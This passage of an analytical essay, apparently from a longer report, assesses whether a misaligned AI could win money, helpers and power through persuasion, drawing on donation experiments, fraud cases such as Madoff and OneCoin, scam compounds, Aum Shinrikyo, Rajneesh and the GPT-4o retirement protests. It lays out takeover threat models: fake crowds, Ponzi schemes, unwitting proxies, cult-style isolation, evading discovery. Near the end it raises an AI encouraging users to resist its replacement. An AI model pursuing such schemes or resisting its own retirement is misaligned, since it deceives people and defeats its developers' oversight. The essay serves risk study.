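More data might still uncover something better. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay from the GPT-3 era, estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute practice chats with people paid $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as the reward model learned from. But the essay also notes that what people say right after a chat is a poor guide to what they will believe or do later. Though an AI can learn within minutes which appeal gets a small donation, it would need two years to learn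 which appeal keeps an engineer loyal for that long.

### Coordinating the conversations

Copies could also work as a team. One might tell an engineer that her manager supports a plan, while another tells the manager that the engineer supports it. The AI could introduce sympathizers to one another, or invent a crowd of supporters to make an idea look popular. A human organization can do these things too, but its members have to brief one another and may disagree or defect.

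The experiments described so far cannot show how much coordination adds, because each participant talked with one persuader at a time. An AI could invent a crowd to start what economists call an "information cascade", in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and their agreement then persuades still more people. But the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier says in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that such cascades fail to develop in experiments, because every group contains enough stubborn people who ignore the others.

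Coordinating many people also conflicts with tailoring the message to each of them. If the AI promises an engineer one thing and her manager another, the two can find out by talking to each other. Telling everyone the same story avoids this but leaves the AI less room to tell each person what they want to hear.

### What a million conversations would raise

The donation study allows a rough estimate of how much money an AI could raise across many conversations. The first two rows of the table multiply the 21.3p that the AI added per £1 bonus by the number of conversations. The other two rows change one assumption each.

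| Scenario | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| 1 million conversations like those in the study | £213,000 |
| 100 million conversations like those in the study | £21.3 million |
| 100 million people approached, of whom 1 in 100 stays to talk | £213,000 |
| 100 million conversations, plus ten gifts of £5 million | £71.3 million |

The first two rows assume that strangers would behave like the participants, who differed from strangers in two ways that make the totals look too high. The researchers paid them about £12 an hour to take part, so ten minutes of a listener's time cost around £2, more than nine times what the AI raised. The researchers had also just given them the money they were asked to donate, and people probably give away an unexpected bonus more easily than their wages. A hundred million is also more people than live in Britain, where the study took place, and persuading the same people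 again may not work as well.

The £1 cap on donations could make the totals too low, since nobody could give more. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors over seven years, or about £36.50 per donor. That total is nearly four times what the AI would raise from a million conversations, but the firm's figures count only people who gave, so they don't show how much it raised per conversation.

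A few very large gifts would matter more than any of these adjustments. One gift of £1 million raises as much as 4.7 million conversations. If one listener in ten million eventually gave £5 million, as in the last row of the table, a hundred million conversations would reach ten such people, and their gifts would total more than twice everyone else's.

Scale might therefore help an AI most by letting it search for rare people, whether they have a fortune to give or a password to share. Very rich people are easy to identify, but many have staff who deal with strangers for them. Finding unknown sympathizers takes many conversations, and most of those it finds will have little to give.

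### Getting people to listen

All these totals depend on how many people the AI can reach. Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that researchers pay too little attention to this. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect was about one and a half times that of the elite debaters. By this reasoning, a debater with twice the AI's audience would have had more total influence.

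Whether this argument is reassuring depends on where the AI is running. An AI that has escaped onto rented computers must find an audience, while one that runs inside a popular assistant already has a large one. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. However, the assistant's developer can inspect its conversations and change or withdraw the model.

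Hackenburg and colleagues list several obstacles for an AI without an audience. Messaging services and other platforms verify who their users are, and they may become stricter as AI improves. An AI that opened a million accounts would have to get a million identities past those checks. People's attention is also scarce. A hundred million ten-minute conversations would take almost 17 million hours and compete with work, family and every other message on people's phones. Some of those messages would argue the opposite, perhaps with the help of an equally persuasive AI.

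People might also learn to dismiss anything they recognize as AI-generated. This is currently the weakest of the obstacles, because labeling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in experiments.

The risk of discovery grows with every conversation. If each one has a small, independent chance *p* of leading to the AI's discovery, the chance of discovery after *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is only 0.1 percent after a thousand conversations, but 63 percent after a million and over 99.99 percent after ten million. Discovery might not matter to an AI running an open charity appeal, but one secretly recruiting helpers would have to limit its conversations or make the risk in each one extremely low. Limiting them would give up much of the advantage of scale.

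Real conversations are linked, which could make things worse for the AI. Once investigators identify one copy's methods, they can search for the same methods in other conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which leaves more false claims for others to notice.

People may also react badly. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research in which people often overlooked personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the ads.

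### Are people too hard to fool?

Mercier has a deeper objection to the idea of winning over millions of people. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think, and that mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never changes public opinion much.

Mercier's argument starts with evolution. Communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, because listeners harmed by it would evolve to ignore it. Chimpanzees, for example, generally ignore a person who points to where something is, since they have little reason to trust others. Humans can safely accept far more information because they check what they hear and who is telling them, which he calls "open vigilance". He thinks people today more often go wrong by rejecting something true than by accepting something false.

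Mercier also doubts that people who profess a strange belief will act on it. Someone with real evidence of a crime at work tends to be frightened and keep quiet, but people who claim that an all-powerful CIA organized the September 11 attacks say so openly, as if they had nothing to fear from the agency. An AI could likewise get millions of people to agree with it and still have few who would risk anything on its behalf.

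The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Mercier about some hard cases, including amateur share traders who lose their savings. Mercier replied that most of them resemble gamblers, who need no persuading to do something they already find attractive. He was less sure about multilevel marketing, in which people buy goods to resell and recruit their friends as sellers. He guessed that most participants lose little and enjoy some of it, but said he did not know the data. Wiblin suggested that these schemes succeed because the invitation comes from a friend.

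Mercier's case that people are hard to fool is strongest for broadcasts. He says people are right to be skeptical when they can't tell where a claim comes from and can't argue with whoever is making it. With friends and colleagues they can do both, and he thinks they mostly change their minds when they should. A chatbot can answer objections as a colleague would, which removes one of the reasons for skepticism. This is consistent with measurements showing that conversation is more persuasive than written messages. Mercier argues that good arguments change people's minds, but participants in the AI experiments had trouble telling accurate claims from false ones, and vigilance doesn't help much against a false claim that the listener can't check.

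A trusted assistant that someone uses every day differs even more from a broadcast. *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts the evolutionary argument for short contacts with strangers, but holds that the main limit on persuasion so far has been the time one person can spend on another. A spouse or close friend probably influences someone far more than any advertisement, and AI could give everyone that kind of attention. The essay describes an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its user can check. The user then starts to trust it on matters they can't check, and eventually lets it decide which news they see.

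Such an assistant would only need its users to come back before the effect of the last conversation wore off, so it would not have to change anyone's mind permanently. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so a daily user would return well before the effect was gone.

Vigilance offers less protection here, because it includes trusting sources that have been right before. The eight-week trial gives some reason to be cautious about this argument. The chatbot's hidden instructions barely changed its users' views, although they had used it for only a few months and it rarely raised the subject. People may also trust an assistant's facts without trusting its requests. Someone who relies on it for news and medical questions, or an official who relies on it for briefings, could still balk when it asks for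 money or a password.

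## How con artists and Ponzi schemes turn persuasion into money

People sometimes send their life savings to strangers they know only from text messages. Fraud is the best evidence of how much money persuasion alone can obtain, because victims get nothing of value in return. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts the year's reported losses at $20.9 billion. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which scammers persuade people to put money into fake trading accounts, caused the largest losses, at $7.2 billion across 61,559 complaints, or about $117,000 per complaint.

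In the donation experiment, by contrast, an AI raised an extra 21p per conversation. Part of the difference is that con artists choose their victims and may keep talking to them for months. What they offer also matters, because people seem to hand over far more money when they expect to get richer than when they expect to do good. Fake charities accounted for only $7.9 million of the losses reported to the FBI, less than a thousandth as much as investment fraud of all kinds. The true gap is probably smaller, since donors may never discover that a charity was fake.

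### The stages of a confidence trick

Con artists win a victim's trust before taking their money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes how this works in romance-baiting, based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia.

The scammers start by choosing a target. They send large numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and use the first few conversations to learn each person's age, job, family background and investment experience. They drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or keeps expressing doubts.

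They then spend weeks or months building trust by writing every day, taking an interest in the victim's life and sharing invented stories about their own. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask detailed questions about that work. The scammers bring up investing gradually, as advice from a friend who has done well at it.

The scammers then give the victim a small early reward. The victim puts some money into a trading website that the scammers control, watches it appear to grow and can often withdraw a little. The withdrawal is convincing because the money is real. It costs the scammers almost nothing because they are returning part of the victim's own deposit, so even a persuader with no money can appear to pay returns.

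After that, senior staff take over and press for a much larger investment, which they say is urgent. The FBI adds that scammers may offer loans so that victims can invest more. When victims try to withdraw their money, the scammers stall by demanding taxes and fees or blaming a frozen account or a system error, and they use each excuse to ask for more money. Some victims later pay a second scammer who promises to recover what the first one took. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025.

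Victims can stay convinced for a long time. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being scammed. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. In the policy experiments, by contrast, most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. But scammers keep talking to their victims, and they continue only with people who respond. Nobody knows how many people ignored the first message for each one who lost money, so we can't tell from the losses how persuasive an average conversation is.

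### Three large frauds

Bernard Madoff used his New York investment firm to run a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, while telling clients that he was buying shares in large companies for them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), which sets out the charges against him, dates the fraud from at least the 1980s to December 2008. Irving Picard, the trustee responsible for recovering the money, puts customers' losses at about $20 billion in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. The firm had about 4,800 client accounts, and other people had invested through "feeder" funds that passed their money on to Madoff. A government fund eventually compensated 40,930 victims in 127 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department’s Tenth Distribution Provides Over $4 Billion In Nearly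 Full Recovery*.

Madoff had more than a persuasive manner. He had been chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, and his firm had a real trading business alongside the fake one. He hired office staff, many with little experience in finance, who produced tens of thousands of false statements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his brother was the firm's chief compliance officer. One employee had been inventing trades since the early 1970s.

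Madoff also needed a bank, and from 1986 his main one was JPMorgan. The U.S. Department of Justice later described their relationship when it brought criminal charges against the bank. Another bank became suspicious of his transactions, reported them and closed his account in about 1996. Madoff moved the money to JPMorgan, and the fraud went on for another 12 years. In 2007 a senior JPMorgan employee told the bank's chief risk officer that people suspected a Ponzi scheme. The bank limited its own investment but did not alert the American authorities. This suggests that an AI's fraud might also survive suspicion, since the money kept moving even though several professionals had doubts. But Madoff had spent decades becoming someone banks were reluctant to question.

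OneCoin grew much faster and relied less on a single person's reputation. Ruja Ignatova and Karl Sebastian Greenwood founded it in 2014 and sold a worthless cryptocurrency as the next Bitcoin. It took in more than $4 billion from at least 3.5 million people between late 2014 and late 2016, according to the IRS's *Co-founder of multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency scheme “OneCoin” sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2023). That is a little over $1,100 per person. Bloomberg Law's *‘Cryptoqueen’ Sidekick Gets 20 Years For $4 Billion Ponzi* quotes the judge saying that Madoff would never have targeted these victims because they "were too small."

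OneCoin's own customers did most of the persuading, earning commissions for recruiting others. Greenwood, who led this network, received 5 percent of worldwide sales, or about $300 million. The founders therefore had to pay recruiters instead of talking to 3.5 million people themselves. They also needed help hiding the proceeds, and their launderers moved money through banks in at least 21 countries. One of the launderers, law firm partner Mark Scott, laundered about $400 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Law Firm Partner Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*.

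Online relationship scams are an ongoing industry made up of many separate scams, each of which can last for months. The FBI's $7.2 billion figure covers cryptocurrency investment scams reported in one year, mostly by Americans. Criminal organizations run much of the industry from guarded compounds, where they force trafficked workers to write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* identifies more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some of the equipment is cheap. One worker had heard that a copy of a fake trading website cost a little over $200. Labor is the main expense. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87 percent found targets and built trust, and the rest handled the final requests, management, technology and money laundering.

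An AI could replace much of that 87 percent, since they write messages from a script. The remaining work is harder to do with words. In all three frauds, talk brought the money in, but other people had to hold, move and hide it. The fraudsters paid most of these people and threatened others, so these frauds fit only the looser readings of "alone". Cryptocurrency removes one obstacle, because anyone with the right digital key can hold it without a bank's permission. But turning it into ordinary money usually still requires a business that checks its customers' identities.

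### The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme

A Ponzi scheme that stops attracting deposits eventually runs out of cash. Suppose a fraudster collects £1 million, promises a return of 10 percent a month and earns nothing by investing the money. If investors withdraw only their interest, the scheme pays out £100,000 a month, and the cash lasts ten months without new deposits. If the fraudster diverts half of it at the start, the remaining £500,000 lasts five months. In general, the cash lasts (1 − *d*)/*r* months, where *d* is the share diverted and *r* is the promised monthly return.

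| Promised return | Cash lasts, nothing diverted | Cash lasts, half diverted | Debt after a year if everyone reinvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a month | 10 months | 5 months | £3.14 million |
| 5 percent a month | 20 months | 10 months | £1.80 million |
| 1 percent a month | 100 months | 50 months | £1.13 million |

When investors leave their interest in the scheme, the fraudster can pay them later but owes them more. At 10 percent a month, deposits of £1 million grow on paper to about £3.1 million in a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), while the fraudster still has at most £1 million. If investors holding a third of the supposed total ask for their money, the fraudster can't pay them all. If half the cash is already gone, the fraudster can't cover requests for even a sixth of the total.

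New deposits also keep the scheme going longer, but they add to what it owes. Once the original cash has run out, each month's new deposits must equal 10 percent of everything invested so far, so total deposits must grow by 10 percent a month. Starting from £1 million, they would have to reach about £304 million after five years and £93 billion after ten. A very persuasive AI could keep this up for longer than a human, but it would eventually run out of people with money to invest.

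Madoff's scheme lasted for decades partly because many clients left their supposed profits with him. His firm's last statements showed balances of $64.8 billion, more than three times what customers had really lost. In August 2008, during the financial crisis, the main account held $5.6 billion, less than a tenth of the stated balances. Withdrawals had reduced it to about $234 million by his arrest on December 11.

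OneCoin's founders could limit this risk because they set the coin's price themselves. They raised it from €0.50 to about €29.95 and never lowered it, so members could see large gains without receiving any cash. Even so, they soon issued coins that did not exist in their own records. In August 2015 Ignatova warned Greenwood about 1.3 billion "fake coins" and said the problem needed serious thought.

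An AI that raised money this way would have to spend it on something lasting, such as computing power, before the scheme collapsed. These frauds provide little evidence that it could, because the fraudsters rarely tried. Greenwood bought designer clothes and property and paid part of the price of a yacht. Madoff diverted more than $250 million to support his trading businesses, but he paid most of what he took to other investors. An AI could save more because it wouldn't need personal luxuries, but the more it diverted, the sooner the scheme would collapse.

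### What AI has done so far

Scammers already use AI heavily, but as a writing tool. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply or a translation, or had it polish their own drafts. The paper found no operation that had automated a whole scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI, though falling prices could change that. They also said that syndicates trusted only their best people with the final request for money, which shows what the syndicates were willing to risk in 2025 but doesn't show that an AI would have failed.

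The same researchers ran the week-long test in which an AI partner got more compliance than a human one. It had only 22 participants. When asked to install a harmless app, about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. The researchers had designed the AI's personality, planned each day's conversation and built software that added typing errors and delays. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and none of a professional scammer's experience. But the AI wrote the messages and won participants' trust by itself, which is the most labor-intensive part of the scam.

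AI can also find its own information about a target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails tailored to individual recipients. Their system searched the Internet for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email with a link. Among 101 participants in four groups, 54 percent of those who received AI emails clicked the link, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for an ordinary spam message.

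Humans built the system and wrote its instructions. The participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than sending money. The researchers estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, mainly by cutting the labor for each target. AI can also help defenders. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block legitimate mail. The models in this study are now two years old, and both attackers and defenders have better ones.

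The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million. The $893 million could be much too low, since many victims don't realize that AI wrote the messages. It could also overstate what AI achieved, because a complaint counts as AI-related whether AI ran the conversation or only supplied a fake video for a human scammer. Bengio and colleagues describe AI scams as well documented but note that systematic data on how common they are is limited. These figures don't measure how much money an AI could take without human partners.

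The best-known AI persona to attract money openly is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey set up on the social network X in 2024. That July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by a joke religion in the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, whose market value passed $1 billion within weeks and then fell steeply.

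Ayrey ran the account and reviewed the chatbot's posts, while other people created the coin and traded it. The billion dollars was the latest price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, not money given to the chatbot, and trying to sell them all would have driven the price down. Still, Truth Terminal attracted a large gift and a crowd of speculators without pretending to be human. Many of the buyers were probably hoping to sell at a higher price, so the case is better evidence of an AI attracting attention than of one earning trust.

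### Whether an AI could do the same

Madoff and OneCoin are famous because they became so large, which makes them a poor guide to what a con artist can expect. The FBI's examples of success against call-center fraud include a network in India that took $48.7 million from more than 600 Americans and another that took about $40 million from over 500. Both were big enough to appear in a national report, but each took only about a hundredth of what OneCoin did. Frauds that fail in their first week don't appear in any report. Most of the AI's schemes would probably stay small, as most human ones do.

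Con artists also have to keep the money they take. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent, but these cases covered only a small fraction of the year's losses. The team depends on victims reporting quickly, and victims who still believe in the investment don't report it. A scam that keeps its victims convinced for longer is therefore harder to stop in time than a crude one.

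The authorities can also recover money years later. Madoff's direct customers have received nearly $15.4 billion, including advances from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, an industry-financed body that protects brokerage customers (SIPC 2026). Most of the money recovered by 2018 came from lawsuits against customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited (Fortune 2018). People whom an AI paid with stolen money might likewise have to give it back. But recovery can also fall far short of the losses. The U.S. Department of Justice has just over $40 million available for OneCoin's victims, about 1 percent of what they invested.

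An AI could improve its odds by running many schemes at once. If each scheme had, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in $100 million, an AI that ran 1,000 independent schemes would have a 63 percent chance of at least one such success. One con artist would almost certainly never have one. Keeping the schemes independent would be difficult, however. In March 2025 the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze helped the banks stop the payment. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom the fraudsters had told to forward the money to Hong Kong. An AI that used unwitting proxies like this would need a great many of them, or one discovery could expose several schemes.

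A misaligned AI might do better to avoid schemes that have to collapse. North Korea's government has reportedly sent thousands of people abroad to get remote computing jobs at foreign companies under false pretenses, and uses their wages to help fund its weapons program. Once hired, they are paid for work, so the income can continue until an employer discovers who they are. An AI could earn money in the same way, or raise it lawfully from customers, donors and investors who knew they were dealing with an AI. Lawful money would arrive more slowly but be much safer to keep. It would also depend more on the AI's other skills, and on a person or company willing to sign the contracts and hold the account. If that person or company kept the money, the AI would have trouble suing to recover it.

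## How cult leaders turn persuasion into followers

A con artist only needs a victim's money, but an AI seeking power would also need people to sign its contracts, look after its hardware and keep its secrets, perhaps for years. Cult leaders have obtained that kind of service from people who began as strangers. Scholars often prefer the term "new religious movement", because "cult" is usually an insult and people apply it to harmless groups too.

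### From a first conversation to obedience

Cults vary widely, but many take recruits through similar steps. The table shows how much of each step an AI could carry out remotely.

| Step | What a cult does | What an AI could do remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people in transition | Meets them through classes, shops and friends | Nearly all of it |
| Early affection | Surrounds guests with attention and praise | Nearly all of it |
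| Isolation | Moves members into communes, away from family | Encourage withdrawal, but not enforce it |
| Rising commitments | Asks for time, then money, then everything | Most of it |
| Policing by other members | Has members report doubts and stop departures | Collect reports, but not stop anyone leaving |

Cult recruiters do best with people whose lives are unsettled. The nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Aum, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. The group met them through campus yoga classes, computer stores and noodle shops. An AI inside a popular assistant wouldn't need such places to find unsettled people, because many users already tell chatbots about their breakups, lost jobs and doubts.

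Next, the group shows the newcomer affection. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) looks back on her research into the Unification Church, or Moonies. According to a review of her earlier book in The Spectator (1984), the church's hosts never left a guest alone. One told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and others gave her a rose for being the "beautiful person of the weekend". Chatbots can produce this kind of praise at any hour.

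Isolation is much harder to arrange from a distance. When one visitor to a Unification Church workshop in Barrytown, New York, insisted on going home, the hosts promised to call a taxi and never did. The visitor called one, but then the visitor's backpack went missing until the visitor threatened to sue. Aum's most committed members left their families to live in communes. Members who lived elsewhere kept meeting people who didn't share their beliefs, which could weaken those beliefs. An AI can take up hours of someone's day and tell them that their family doesn't understand them, but it can't stop their family from visiting.

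Commitments then grow in small stages. An Aum member might start with a yoga class, then pay for an initiation, and finally hand over a house. For the inner circle, the stages included crimes. In 1988 a follower died during a religious exercise, and Aum's leaders hid the death to avoid a scandal. Early the next year they killed a member who wanted to leave and reveal it. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and leaving harder, because everyone involved was now guilty. An AI could start the same process by asking someone for a minor illegal favor.

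Members also police one another. Barker found that Unification Church members could hardly discuss their doubts, because other members might feel obliged to report them to the leaders. Former members of other groups have described behaving as though God were always watching. An AI on someone's phone could come closer to constant surveillance than any cult leader has. Aum also kidnapped people who had left, which requires physical force.

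### Few people join, and most of them leave

Barker tracked more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's review, 4 percent were full-time members after two years. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

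Four percent may be high for such a large request. Only about 1 percent of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves, and they then went home to their jobs and families. But the people in Barker's study had already agreed to spend days at a workshop, which made them unusual. The rate among everyone a member stopped in the street must have been far lower.

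If 4 percent of workshop guests become lasting members, a group would need 25,000 guests to gain 1,000 such members. An AI could talk to that many people for little money, but it would still have to find 25,000 people willing to listen for a whole weekend.

Departures also limit how large a group can get. A group that recruits 100 people a year and loses half its members each year will level off at 200 members. Something like this happened to the Unification Church in Britain, which had fewer than 150 members while much of the public believed it had tens of thousands. When students in British Columbia told Barker that the province had hundreds of Moonies, she spent two days looking and found that there were only four.

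An AI planning a takeover would presumably want followers who give up a great deal, but large demands keep groups small. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's scholarly profile, *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the group's harsh exercises and insistence that members leave their families appealed to a zealous minority and put off most young Japanese. Aum had 15 followers in 1984 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, or roughly one in every 12,500 people there. Reader's *Globally Aum* (2012) ranks it among the country's smaller and less successful new religions.

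### What Aum's followers gave it

Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partially sighted acupuncturist from a poor family. Former followers remember him as charismatic, strict, kind and good at explaining how his teachings solved their problems. What they gave him is the best evidence that persuasion can produce much more than donations.

A staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), lists a physicist, an organic chemist, a heart specialist and a former researcher at Japan's space agency among Aum's members. The group's science ministry reportedly had more than 300 people. By then Aum was attracting recruits with its resources as well as its religion. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who led the production of the nerve agent sarin, reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university.

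Aum was also rich, with assets that Japanese officials estimated at about $1 billion, or around $100,000 for each member in Japan. The per-person figure is close to the average loss in the cryptocurrency frauds reported to the FBI. Many members gave everything they had, and some paid $10,000 a month for headgear that was supposed to match their brain waves to Asahara's. But not all of the money came from persuasion. Aum also ran shops and restaurants, probably sold illegal drugs, and collected $9.2 million from one community in exchange for leaving town.

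Aum recruited inside the armed forces and the police. Former members told the Senate staff that about 100 current or former soldiers had joined, though the Japanese military admitted to only 20. Some of these recruits trained other members or helped with burglaries. Soldiers also warned Aum that the police planned to raid it in March 1995.

Asahara's inner circle was extremely obedient. When he chose the physician Tomomasa Nakagawa to help kill a lawyer who was investigating Aum, Nakagawa said he felt elated because he took the order as recognition of his spiritual progress. This obedience took years of living together under one teacher to develop, and Asahara got it from only a few people.

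### Why Aum came nowhere near power

Asahara first tried to gain influence openly. Aum formed a party for Japan's parliamentary election of February 1990, spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. People who would never have considered joining Aum had no reason to vote for it, and the press mocked the campaign. Asahara then told his followers that most of humanity was beyond saving, and Aum began trying in earnest to make weapons.

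Reader considers the failure to attract enough followers a major reason for this turn to violence. A misaligned AI that failed to win people over might also become more dangerous if it concluded that persuasion would never get it what it wanted.

Aum's biological weapons program appears to have harmed nobody. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated the program in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) through interviews and correspondence with former leaders. The man in charge had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that such work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". Persuading the scientist to join did not give him that skill. Aum would have needed to recruit a different specialist, and its leaders may not have known enough to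 see that.

The chemical program did kill people, but far fewer than Asahara wanted. Prosecutors said he planned to make 70 tons of sarin within 40 days of completing a factory. A batch produced in early 1994 weighed 30 kilograms, less than a two-thousandth of that amount, and an accident later stopped work at the plant. Aum's sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 in Tokyo the following March, and injured thousands. The death toll was far below the ten million of a global catastrophe.

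Secrecy kept Aum from making full use of most of its members. Bleek says that about a dozen insiders personally carried out the attacks and murders, while other members helped without knowing what they were part of. Four men who worked on the sarin factory told the police that they hadn't known its purpose. Aum told about 200 members that their military training was preparation for acting in a war film. These lies worked, but members who didn't know the real purpose couldn't help plan for war or point out flaws in the plan.

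The need to hide also interrupted Aum's weapons work. In 1990 the police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the group dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. Aum was luckier in 1993, when neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. The police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. An AI recruiting in secret might also benefit from inattentive authorities, but it could hardly rely on that.

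Organization may have mattered as much as expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that management and working conditions largely decide whether a biological weapons program succeeds, even when it has the necessary information and experts. She finds that the same constraints affected Aum. Asahara changed priorities on a whim, and his followers spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines. The group also beat members who fell short in their religious exercises. Members would have had good reason not to tell Asahara that his idea was impossible.

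A superintelligent AI could avoid these mistakes by choosing the right specialists, setting sensible goals and correcting its followers' technical errors. But it would then be relying on skill in strategy and science, and persuasion would only supply the workers. An AI that was brilliant at persuasion and ordinary at everything else would resemble Asahara in the relevant ways, except perhaps for his whims. Bleek warns that Aum failed partly because it was inept, so a more careful group might do more damage with the same resources.

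More damage would not have given Aum control of Japan. It had 24 departments modeled on the Japanese government, including ministries of defense and education, but nobody outside the group took orders from them. The soldiers' warning about the police raid let Aum strike first, and the subway attack delayed the raid by two days. The police then searched Aum's buildings, arrested hundreds of members, and caught Asahara in May.

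Accounts differ on how quickly the followers left. The Senate staff, who visited Japan five months after the attack, reported no dramatic loss of members there and said that Aum was still recruiting. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says that 80 to 90 percent of members left in an exodus that began in May 1995. Either way, some people stayed loyal to a group whose leaders had confessed to mass murder. An AI might keep a small core of believers after the public discovered what it was doing, but it would lose the larger organization around them.

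### How Rajneesh's followers tried to win a county

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had more success in politics than Aum, though only locally. In 1981 they bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in Wasco County, Oregon, and began building a town there called Rajneeshpuram. Some also moved to Antelope, a nearby town with a few dozen residents, and soon had enough votes to take over its council.

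Wasco County had about 20,000 people, too many for the commune to outvote. Before the 1984 county election, the group bused in several thousand homeless people and offered them food and shelter, hoping they would register and vote for its candidates. Officials then required new voters to prove their eligibility at hearings. Members of the group had also put salmonella on restaurant salad bars to see whether they could make opponents too ill to vote. They sickened 751 people, but the group did not gain control of the county. By the end of 1985, Rajneesh had left the United States after a plea deal over immigration fraud, and the commune was breaking up.

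Devoted followers were enough to capture a town council because they were willing to move to the town. An AI with the same number of followers scattered around the world would have to persuade them to live in one place before they could outvote anyone. The homeless people came for food and a bed, so even this small bid for power had come to rely on more than persuasion by the time it failed.

### Devotion to chatbots

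Some people have already become devoted to AI systems that, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to recruit them. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI made the standard model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 of their posts. About 27 percent expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student said GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

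Followers appear to have rescued an AI from its developer in this case, but OpenAI only had to keep offering a product that paying customers wanted. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, and this time the protests did not bring the model back. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts made between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement, when the campaign failed.

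The movement was international, with posts in 38 languages, but small. Wu counted fewer than one account for every 100,000 people who use a leading AI system each week, though many sympathizers probably never posted. About 11 percent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. Signing a petition requires little sacrifice, and neither study describes supporters giving up their jobs or breaking the law for GPT-4o.

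These people acted for a model without belonging to any organization, which should worry AI developers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead users to fight its retirement. An AI that wanted to avoid replacement could deliberately encourage such a campaign. Wu and Lai studied users' public posts, so they can't tell us whether GPT-4o had encouraged any of those users in private.

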